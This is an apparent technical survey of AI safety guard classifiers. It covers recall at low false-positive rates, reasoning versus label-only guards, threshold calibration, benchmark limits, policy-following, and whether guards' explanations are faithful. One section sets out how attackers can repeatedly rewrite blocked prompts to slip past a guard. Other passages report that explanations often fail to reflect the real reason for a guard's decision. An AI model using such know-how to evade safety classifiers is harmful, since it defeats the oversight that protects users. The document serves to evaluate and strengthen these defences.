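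Two guard models can perform about equally on the sources they were trained on and very differently on others. Mo and colleagues held out all examples from ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set and trained guard models on the other seven sources. On new examples from those seven, Qwen3Guard-8B and Llama Guard 3 scored within a point of each other. On the two held-out sources, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 66.1 and Qwen3Guard-8B had 36.9.

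## Testing at low false-alarm rates and on unfamiliar inputs

An F1 score measures a guard's performance at one threshold, usually 0.5. Most operators can't use that threshold, because nearly all real traffic is harmless and even a modest false-positive rate produces more false alarms than they can review. They raise the threshold until the number of false alarms is manageable. Two guards with the same F1 can perform very differently at these higher thresholds.

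Suppose two guards each classify 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts:

| | Harmful flagged at 0.5 | Harmless flagged at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 | Harmful flagged once only 10 harmless ones are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 800 | 100 | 0.84 | 450 |
| Guard B | 800 | 100 | 0.84 | 100 |

Most of Guard A's false alarms score around 0.6, so a higher threshold removes them and still flags many of the harmful prompts. Guard B's false alarms score as high as its correct detections, so a higher threshold removes both.

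### Setting a threshold from label probabilities

A guard's score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two labels:

s = p("unsafe") / (p("unsafe") + p("safe")).

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmful inputs that score above the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within the chosen limit.

To find τ for a 1% FPR, a developer scores 1,000 harmless inputs and sets τ to the eleventh-highest score, so that ten inputs score above it. If τ is 0.91, the shopkeeper's question about security tags passes with a score of 0.62, although a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged it. The expected FPR on new traffic is slightly higher, 11/1,001 or 1.1%, because a new harmless input is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, uses this kind of calibration on 192 legitimate replies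 and allows at most three alerts.

The method needs scores that differ. If 50 harmless inputs tie for the highest score, the developer can flag all 50 or none of them, but not 10.

### Recall with reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how written reasoning affects recall at low false-positive rates. The tasks were classifying prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and detecting answers that a supplied document doesn't support. They tested general language models, reasoning models, and models trained further for each task. With reasoning off, they started the output at the label field and read the probabilities there. With reasoning on, they let the model finish its rationale before reading the probabilities.

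The table gives recall on the safety task, averaged over nine test sets weighted by size. Only the first model had further training, on GuardReasoner's data.

| Model | 1% FPR, off | 1% FPR, on | 3% FPR, off | 3% FPR, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 40.0% | 13.8% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 49.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 54.4% | 44.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.7% | 8.1% | 52.2% | 27.3% |
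| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 39.9% | 22.3% | 55.5% | 43.4% |
| K2-Think | 39.8% | 16.1% | 55.4% | 37.7% |

Reasoning lowered recall for every model at both false-alarm limits. At the default threshold, however, it raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would wrongly choose reasoning for a service that needs few false alarms.

Part of that accuracy gain may come from a badly placed threshold. On OpenAI's moderation set, turning reasoning on raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered its AUC from 0.950 to 0.921. With reasoning off, the model ranked the examples better but flagged too many of them at a threshold of 0.5, which an operator can correct by moving the threshold.

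The results for detecting unsupported answers were more mixed. On CovidQA, a set of questions about medical documents, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its FPR on CovidQA was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so it had few confident false alarms to remove. Checking an answer against a document resembles checking a message against a long policy, so the safety results may not apply to guards that take a policy as input.

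### LeanGuard's recall at 1% FPR

Na found a similar gap between LeanGuard and a reasoning guard. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard.

Rescaling the scores can't close this gap. Dividing a guard's log-odds by 4 turns a score of 0.999 into 0.85, but every input keeps its rank, and recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the ranking. (Sixteen-bit arithmetic can create extra ties, since in the common bfloat16 format every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. A developer should compute scores in higher precision before blaming the model.)

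LeanGuard is an encoder and the reasoning guard is a decoder, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The label-only Llama from Na's same-base comparison would be a better control. Chegini and colleagues' comparison is cleaner in this respect because each model serves as its own control.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reports a second case, with guards that read images as well as text. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% FPR. The scores of Na's label-only guard, ResponseGuard, matched its accuracy fairly well, differing by 4.3 percentage points on average. When ResponseGuard passed the half of cases it was least sure about to another reviewer, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. An operator can't pick out the least certain half when nearly all the scores are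 0 or 1.

### How a rationale pushes scores to the extremes

Chegini and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless ToxicChat message, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average over many false alarms rose similarly. Some rise was inevitable because they chose examples that the model ended up flagging, but the scores could have stopped at 60% and instead approached 100%.

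The rationale has this effect because the model conditions the label's probability on the rationale it has just written. If seven in ten of the rationales it might write favor "safe", averaging over all of them would give a score of about 0.3. The model writes only one, so the score is near 0 or 1.

Averaging over several rationales would be slow and probably wouldn't help much. In Na's tests of the text guard, resampling the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs, so most averages would stay close to 0 or 1.

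Reasoning prevents many false alarms at the default threshold. In one of Chegini and colleagues' comparisons, a Llama model without reasoning flagged 1,095 safe examples. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new false alarms. But the remaining false alarms tend to have very high scores, and these scores determine the threshold needed for a 1% false-alarm rate.

Chegini and colleagues tried several remedies. Averaging the scores from runs with reasoning on and off helped detect unsupported answers, raising recall on CovidQA to 79.2%. On the safety task, averaging gave recall within about three points of reasoning-off recall, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, for all five general models. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, though turning reasoning off still did better overall. Asking the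 model to state its confidence as a number worked badly, with zero recall at 1% FPR on several test sets. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so different inputs get tied scores.

### Does training on rationales have the same effect?

A classifier that is trained on rationales but outputs only labels does not generate a rationale that could influence its choice of label. Its scores could still become extreme if the training itself made it overconfident.

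The fine-tuned Llama in *Reasoning's Razor* gives the closest evidence, although Chegini and colleagues do not present it that way. They describe a single fine-tuning run on examples that all include rationales, so the reasoning-off results appear to come from a model that learned from rationales but did not write them when classifying. Fine-tuning raised recall at 1% FPR from 31.8% to 40.0% with reasoning off, but lowered it from 29.5% to 13.8% with reasoning on. With reasoning off, many of the fine-tuned model's scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, so the extreme scores seem to come from writing the rationale at inference time.

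This doesn't show that the rationales improved recall. The training examples also have labels, and a version trained on labels alone might have gained as much or more. The moderate scores could also come from the format mismatch, since this model was never trained to answer without a rationale. A model trained on label-first or mixed targets is trained to do that, and its scores may be more extreme. ThinkGuard, which uses label-first targets, had a slightly higher average AUPRC than its labels-only version, but AUPRC covers all thresholds and is weak evidence about performance at a 1% FPR.

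Even a short output before the label can push the score to an extreme. LR-Guard writes the winner first, and the winner already determines the final label, so an operator should take the score from the winner.

Measuring recall at a 1% false-positive rate for the four versions of one model described in the previous section would settle the question. The measurement needs no extra training, only the label probabilities from runs the developer has to do anyway.

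### One million messages

If 0.1% of a million messages are harmful, 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The table applies the published recall figures to this traffic.

| Guard | FPR | False alarms | Harmful messages caught | Flagged messages per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 1% | 9,990 | 448 | 23 |
| Na's reasoning guard | 1% | 9,990 | 101 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, reasoning off | 0.1% | 999 | 198 | 6 |
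| Fine-tuned Llama, reasoning on | 0.1% | 999 | 37 | 28 |

At a 1% FPR, reviewers get the same 9,990 false alarms with either of the first two guards, but they find more than four times as many harmful messages with LeanGuard. Still, 22 of every 23 messages LeanGuard flags are harmless. The FPR would have to be about 0.045% for correct alarms to equal false ones at LeanGuard's recall.

False alarms also accumulate when a guard checks the same text repeatedly. ResponseGuard can check a chatbot's answer after every sentence and stop it partway. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. With ten independent checks at a 1% FPR each, a harmless answer would have a 9.6% chance of being interrupted. The real figure would be lower because successive checks cover mostly the same text. The operator should still measure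 the FPR per answer as well as per check.

### How many harmless inputs a test needs

A classifier that wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless test inputs has a measured false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Over a million harmless messages, that interval corresponds to between 5,000 and 18,000 false alarms. Narrowing it to about a fifth of the estimate on either side takes roughly 100 errors, which requires about 10,000 harmless test inputs at a 1% FPR and about 100,000 at 0.1%.

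Safety benchmarks are far smaller. The largest of the eleven test sets that Liu and colleagues list for RealGuard has 3,021 examples, safe and harmful combined. Aegis has fewer than 130 safe prompts, so a 1% limit allows one false alarm, and recall depends on the second-highest score among those prompts. ToxicChat, with 2,491 safe prompts, allows 24 false alarms at 1% but only 2 at 0.1%. The 0.1% rows in the table above are therefore much less reliable than the others.

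Benchmark results also assume an ideal threshold. Chegini and colleagues report recall at a 1% false-positive rate separately for each test set, but an operator has to choose one threshold in advance for mixed traffic.

Operators have plenty of harmless text. When only 0.1% of messages are harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic has an FPR very close to 1%, so the operator can choose the threshold using 100,000 unlabeled messages. People then need to read only the 1,000 or so flagged messages to find out how many are harmful. Measuring recall is harder, because the harmful messages the guard misses are scattered among the other 99,000.

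### Jailbreaks and alarming words

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports two tests of the WildGuardMix-trained version of LR-Guard on inputs from outside its training data. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around safety measures, LR-Guard caught 96.7% of the harmful prompts and had an F1 of 97.9, compared with 97.6 for its teacher, ARBITER.

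These scores overstate performance because WildJailbreak has roughly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. With that ratio, LR-Guard had a precision of 99% despite an FPR of 9.05%, and a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 95. Largely the same researchers built WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so the attacks may be more familiar than the different names suggest.

RealGuard's developers also tested on WildJailbreak, where RealGuard's F1 was 97.5 at three billion parameters and 95.7 at eight billion, while CoLaGuard-8B's was 88.5. If they used the same mix of prompts, the larger RealGuard barely beat a guard that flags everything, and CoLaGuard did worse than such a guard. F1 is a poor measure for this kind of test, and papers should report recall and FPR separately.

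The second test used XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" On the 250 harmless prompts, LR-Guard raised 10 false alarms, an FPR of 4.0% (with an interval of about 2% to 7%), and ARBITER raised 12, an FPR of 4.8%. On the 200 harmful prompts, LR-Guard missed 9 and ARBITER missed 6. The two guards are about equally good on this test.

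### When the false-positive rate doesn't carry over

The LR-Guard paper also gives the FPR for each combination of training and test data, from one training run each. The table shows FPR first and F1 second.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 16.5%, 88.3 | 17.9%, 83.3 | 4.4%, 70.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 40.1%, 82.4 | 6.1%, 89.1 | 5.3%, 69.6 |
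| ToxicChat | 12.4%, 79.0 | 6.6%, 73.2 | 1.4%, 84.0 |

The version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flags 6% of harmless prompts from WildGuardMix and 40% of harmless prompts from AEGIS 2.0. Its F1 is less than seven points lower on AEGIS 2.0 because it also catches 94% of the harmful prompts in that dataset. Its F1 on AEGIS 2.0 is higher than that of the version trained on ToxicChat, although its FPR is more than three times as high.

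Some of these false alarms probably reflect different definitions of harm. Whatever the cause, a threshold that gives a low FPR on one source can give a very high FPR on another. An operator should set the threshold on recent traffic from the service and recheck it when the traffic changes.

### Shuffled rules and missing rules

Guards that read a policy can also fail when the policy is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested this on existing guards before they built LPG. They first reordered the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict, using GuardSet-X, where one rule decides each label.

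| Guard | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Examples with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B, the only one of these guards built for custom policies, lost the most accuracy. Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more consistent. GuardReasoner-3B became more accurate when the order changed, which suggests that its verdicts depended little on the rules. The large standard deviations of the consistency scores, between 31 and 47 points, follow directly from the averages, as they would for any yes-or-no measure, so they aren't the additional evidence of instability that Li and colleagues take them to be.

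In the second test, the rule removal described earlier, DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" only 36% of the time. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, the model called almost everything safe. DynaGuard-8B therefore seems to respond to whether a list of rules is present and how harmful the content looks, without reliably checking whether any rule forbids the content. For example, if a forum for shop managers deleted its rule against discussing security tags, the guard might still block the shopkeeper's question.

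Qwen3-4B did better on this test, at 64%, but this result calls for some caution. Its F1 with the full policy was only 27, so it often labels examples "safe" even when the policy includes the rule they violate. A developer should report how often the guard flags an example with the rule present and passes the same example without it, because a guard that always outputs "safe" would score zero on that measure.

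Li and colleagues don't give LPG's results on either test, but they compare accuracy on DynaBench before and after shuffling the rules and removing some of the violated ones. LPG's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 72.2%, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. LPG's training varied the rules and their order from example to example, which probably helped. But the altered test set has more safe examples, so it also favors guards that rarely flag anything. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%.

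LPG's advantage on familiar policies mostly disappears on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether AI agents browsing the web have broken a given policy. LPG's F1 was 77.9, compared with 77.6 for GuardReasoner-8B, which had no training on supplied policies, and 87.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Attackers who adapt

All these tests use fixed inputs, but a real attacker can rewrite a blocked prompt and try again. If each rewrite had an independent 3.3% chance of getting past the guard, which is LR-Guard's miss rate on WildJailbreak, an attacker would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

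None of LeanGuard, CoLaGuard, RealGuard, LPG and LR-Guard appears to have been tested against attackers who adapt to it, and DT-Guard's published scores also come from fixed benchmarks. Sai and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. It is therefore unknown whether training on rationales makes a label-only guard harder to fool deliberately.

A useful test would give attackers a fixed number of attempts per request and count how many harmful requests get past the guard and still receive a harmful answer. Some attackers should have the guard's weights, since anyone can download LeanGuard and search for weaknesses offline. The others should see only whether the guard blocked a prompt, because they could use a score to tell whether each rewrite was getting closer to passing. The test should also use the operator's real threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard misses more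 than half of harmful inputs even when nobody has rewritten them to evade it.

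## Explaining a decision when someone asks

Suppose a guard blocks the shopkeeper's question about security tags and the shopkeeper appeals. With an explicit-reasoning guard, the reviewer can read the rationale written at the time of the decision. A label-only guard gives the reviewer just a label, perhaps with an intent and a category, and a score such as 0.93. The reviewer can't tell from that whether the guard misread the question or the policy forbids it. Debugging is also harder, because a developer who would notice that fifty rationales for false alarms all mention the word "thieves" can't see that pattern in fifty high scores.

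Errors inherited from the teacher are also harder to trace. Wen and colleagues warn that flawed explanations in ThinkGuard's training data can pass their biases on to the guard. Their paper includes an example from a DeepSeek model, one of the two models that wrote this data. A chatbot had told a user how to ride the subway without paying, and the exchange was labeled as violence and incitement. To justify the label, the DeepSeek model wrote, "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations." A guard trained on such text may learn to treat fare evasion as violence, and if it outputs only labels, its output won't show why. The developer can still find the training examples most similar to a mistake and read the teacher's rationales for them.

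### Four ways to provide an explanation

ThinkGuard, LR-Guard and RealGuard write an explanation only when someone asks. LPG includes a very short one in every unsafe verdict.

| Guard | Source of the explanation | Added time | Published evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkGuard-8B | The guard itself, in a second round | 1,453 ms, in batches of 8 | None |
| LR-Guard-8B | A second adapter on the same base model | 2,295 ms for one input, 84 ms in batches of 50 | Resemblance to the teacher's text |
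| RealGuard-8B | A separate one-billion-parameter model | 245 ms, in batches of 8 | Ratings by a language model, partly checked by people |
| LPG-4B | The number of the violated rule, in the verdict | A few tokens | None |

ThinkGuard generates its explanation in a second round, after its label. The explanations in its training data always followed correct labels, so it has learned to justify whatever label comes before, and a reviewer will rarely see an explanation that contradicts the label.

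LR-Guard's second adapter, a small set of trained weights, rebuilds the three parts of ARBITER's reasoning from stored results for the prompt and the 32 reasoning tokens. RealGuard passes the conversation and its latent states to a separate model. Liu and colleagues trained this model on shortened rationales and kept its training signal from reaching the guard, so learning to explain could not change the guard's decisions. Neither explainer receives the guard's final label, so either can produce an explanation that supports the opposite label.

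LPG's verdict might read "unsafe, policy 7". Adding the policy number takes almost no extra compute and gives the user a specific rule to contest. It doesn't help someone who reported a threat that the guard let through, because a "safe" verdict cites no rule. Li and colleagues report no accuracy for the cited rules, so a correct "unsafe" may come with the wrong number. LPG also writes "unsafe" before the number, so the cited rule could be chosen to fit the verdict and not be the reason for it.

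### How closely LR-Guard's text matches its teacher's

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* compares the reconstructed text with ARBITER's. Average similarity in meaning ranges from 0.83 to 0.89 across the nine combinations of training and test data, where 1 means identical. One annotator also checked 100 WildGuardMix test examples, half of them safe and half unsafe.

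| Annotator's finding | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| The safe reading keeps the teacher's meaning | 89% |
| The unsafe reading keeps the teacher's meaning | 95% |
| The comparison keeps the teacher's meaning | 84% |
| All three parts keep the teacher's meaning | 72% |
| The comparison agrees with LR-Guard's final label | 85% |

With 100 examples, the last figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%. Only one annotator made these judgments, so we don't know how much they vary from person to person. In 15 of the 100 cases, someone who asked for an explanation would have read a conclusion that didn't match the decision.

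An agreement rate of 85% is little evidence that the text reflects how LR-Guard decided. LR-Guard's published error rates imply that it is right on about 90% of a balanced sample like this one, so a second classifier with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would agree with it almost as often, on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples.

The similarity scores have the same weakness. The adapter has access to the prompt as well as the reasoning tokens, so it could write plausible text in ARBITER's style from the prompt alone. LR-Guard's developers did not test this. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports a similar problem with methods that describe a model's hidden states in words. On some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what a model could work out from the original input.

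Liu and colleagues did run this comparison for RealGuard. They had the language model Qwen3.5-27B rate an explanation as acceptable if it fit the conversation and gave enough support for a judgment.

| What the explainer reads | Acceptable, 3B guard | Acceptable, 8B guard |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and latent states | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| Conversation alone (one explainer for both guards) | 83.8% | 83.8% |
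| Latent states alone | 38.1% | 59.0% |

The latent states add three or four points, and the rest of the explanations' quality comes from reading the conversation. When people rated 386 of the explanations by the same criteria, they agreed with Qwen on 94.8%. But the criteria do not cover whether the guard used the stated reasons, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

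One example shows how an explanation can mislead. A user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, and the chatbot answers that it is not, although digoxin is a heart drug that can kill in overdose. RealGuard labeled the answer unharmful, and the explainer described it as providing factual information.

### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reason for the decision. Resemblance to a teacher's reasoning can't establish that LR-Guard's explanations are faithful, because LR-Guard writes them after deciding. It is also unknown whether ARBITER's written reasoning determines ARBITER's own labels. Suppose LR-Guard blocks the shopkeeper's question only because it contains the word "thieves". The adapter may still write that the user wants to learn how to steal, and the similarity score will be high because ARBITER would have written the same thing.

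Checking an explanation against the input catches invented evidence. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) describes a check of this kind for guards that read images, where a verifier decides whether the image supports each fact in the rationale. However, if a prompt does mention thieves, the explanation "the prompt mentions thieves" would pass this kind of check even if the word had no effect on the label.

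A more direct test is to change the input so that the stated reason no longer applies, then run the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this on general language models. Each model chose among several candidates with short profiles, then explained why it had rejected one of them, for example because the profile gave no date of death. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. Because any added sentence might change the model's answer, Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same profile, and both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

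When three models chose among four candidates, the missing fact changed their choice significantly more often than the irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the original three when they chose among six candidates. With six candidates, even the irrelevant sentence had more effect in the rejected candidate's profile than in the unmentioned one's, so a test without controls would have been misleading. About 32% of the specific reasons were plainly false, because the profile already contained the fact the model called missing.

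A developer could test a guard in the same way. Suppose it allows the shopkeeper's question, and the explanation is that the user's shop is losing stock.

| Version of the prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| "My shop keeps losing stock. How do thieves get the security tags off clothes?" | Nothing |
| "My shop keeps opening late. How do thieves get the security tags off clothes?" | The stated reason |
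| "My shop keeps losing goods. How do thieves get the security tags off clothes?" | Wording in the same place |
| "My shop keeps losing stock. How do thieves get the security tags off coats?" | Wording elsewhere |

If the losses mattered, the "unsafe" score should rise clearly more in the second version than in the last two. The test suits label-only guards because each version takes one short run, and the score shows shifts too small to change the label. The developer can run the test on several hundred explanations and compare the average shift from changing the stated reason with the average shift from the control edits. Repeating the test with explanations written from the conversation alone would show whether access to the guard's hidden states makes explanations more faithful.

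A small shift doesn't always mean the explanation is false, because a prompt can contain two sufficient reasons for a label, and removing one then leaves the label unchanged. The same applies to LPG. If the developer deletes the rule that the guard cited, the verdict should change to "safe" or cite another rule that the content also breaks. Li and colleagues ran a removal test on other guards, but they deleted the rules that annotators had marked as violated. Their test measures whether a guard follows the policy, not whether its own citations are faithful.

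### Is written reasoning any more faithful?

Written reasoning can be unfaithful too, so a label-only guard may lose less explanatory value than it seems. *ConsisGuard* documents reasoning guards that identify a harmful risk and then output "safe", and others that describe a request as benign and then output "unsafe". F1 was also lower on examples where the policy, reasoning and label were less consistent.

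Na argues that a reasoning guard's verdict is usually fixed before it writes the reasoning. When Na resampled the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. Na also fitted a linear probe to predict harmfulness from the model's state at the verdict, then applied it to earlier states. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict.

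The resampling result is weaker than it looks. Na doesn't give the number of samples or inputs, and a majority vote hides variation. If each new sample had an 80% chance of repeating the original verdict, a majority of five would overturn it only 5.8% of the time. Stable verdicts also don't show that the reasoning has no effect, because reasoning that determines the verdict can lead to the same one every time. A better test compares verdicts with and without reasoning. In Chegini and colleagues' comparison of this kind, reasoning changed many of a Llama model's verdicts, correcting most of its false alarms.

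The probe's confidence is only 0.67, whereas Na found that the reasoning guard's own scores at the verdict cluster near 0 and 1. The probe may be detecting how harmful the prompt looks and missing much of what decides the verdict. An average can also stay flat while confidence rises on some inputs and falls on others. Na does not report how often the probe's early reading matches the final verdict on individual inputs.

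Neither measurement shows that written reasoning has no effect on the label, though *ConsisGuard* gives good reason not to trust the reasoning blindly. The practical advantage of written reasoning is that it comes before the label and can affect it. A developer can change a sentence in the rationale, let the model continue from there and see whether the label changes. Developers can't run this test on LR-Guard's reconstructed text.

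*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that the explanations models give for their own decisions help predict their behavior, although some explanations omit a factor that demonstrably affected the decision. This finding is most relevant to ThinkGuard, where the model that chose the label also writes the explanation, and less relevant to RealGuard, where a separate model writes it.

### Choosing by use

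Labels and scores are enough for automatic filtering, since nobody reads most decisions. The operator should store the input, labels, score, threshold and guard version so that a developer can reproduce a decision later. Without the original version, any explanation would have to be generated with an updated guard, which was not used to make the decision.

An explanation can help a human reviewer find the relevant part of a long conversation. RealGuard's separate explainer and the phrases that LR-Guard lists in its routine output both suit this use. Reviewers should judge the conversation themselves before reading the explanation, because a fluent one can make a wrong label seem right. If the explanation contradicts the label, the operator can treat this as a warning and send the case to a second reviewer.

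When the operator must justify a decision to the person affected, none of these explanations is reliable enough by itself. A human reviewer should examine the case and give the rule and facts that support the reviewer's own decision. A cited rule, as in LPG, is a good starting point, especially if deleting it changes the verdict. The operator can also run an explicit-reasoning guard on appealed cases. At 4.4 seconds per query and one appeal per thousand decisions, this adds about 4 milliseconds per decision on average. The guard's rationale supports a new decision and doesn't explain the original one, so the operator should not present it to the shopkeeper as the reason for the block.
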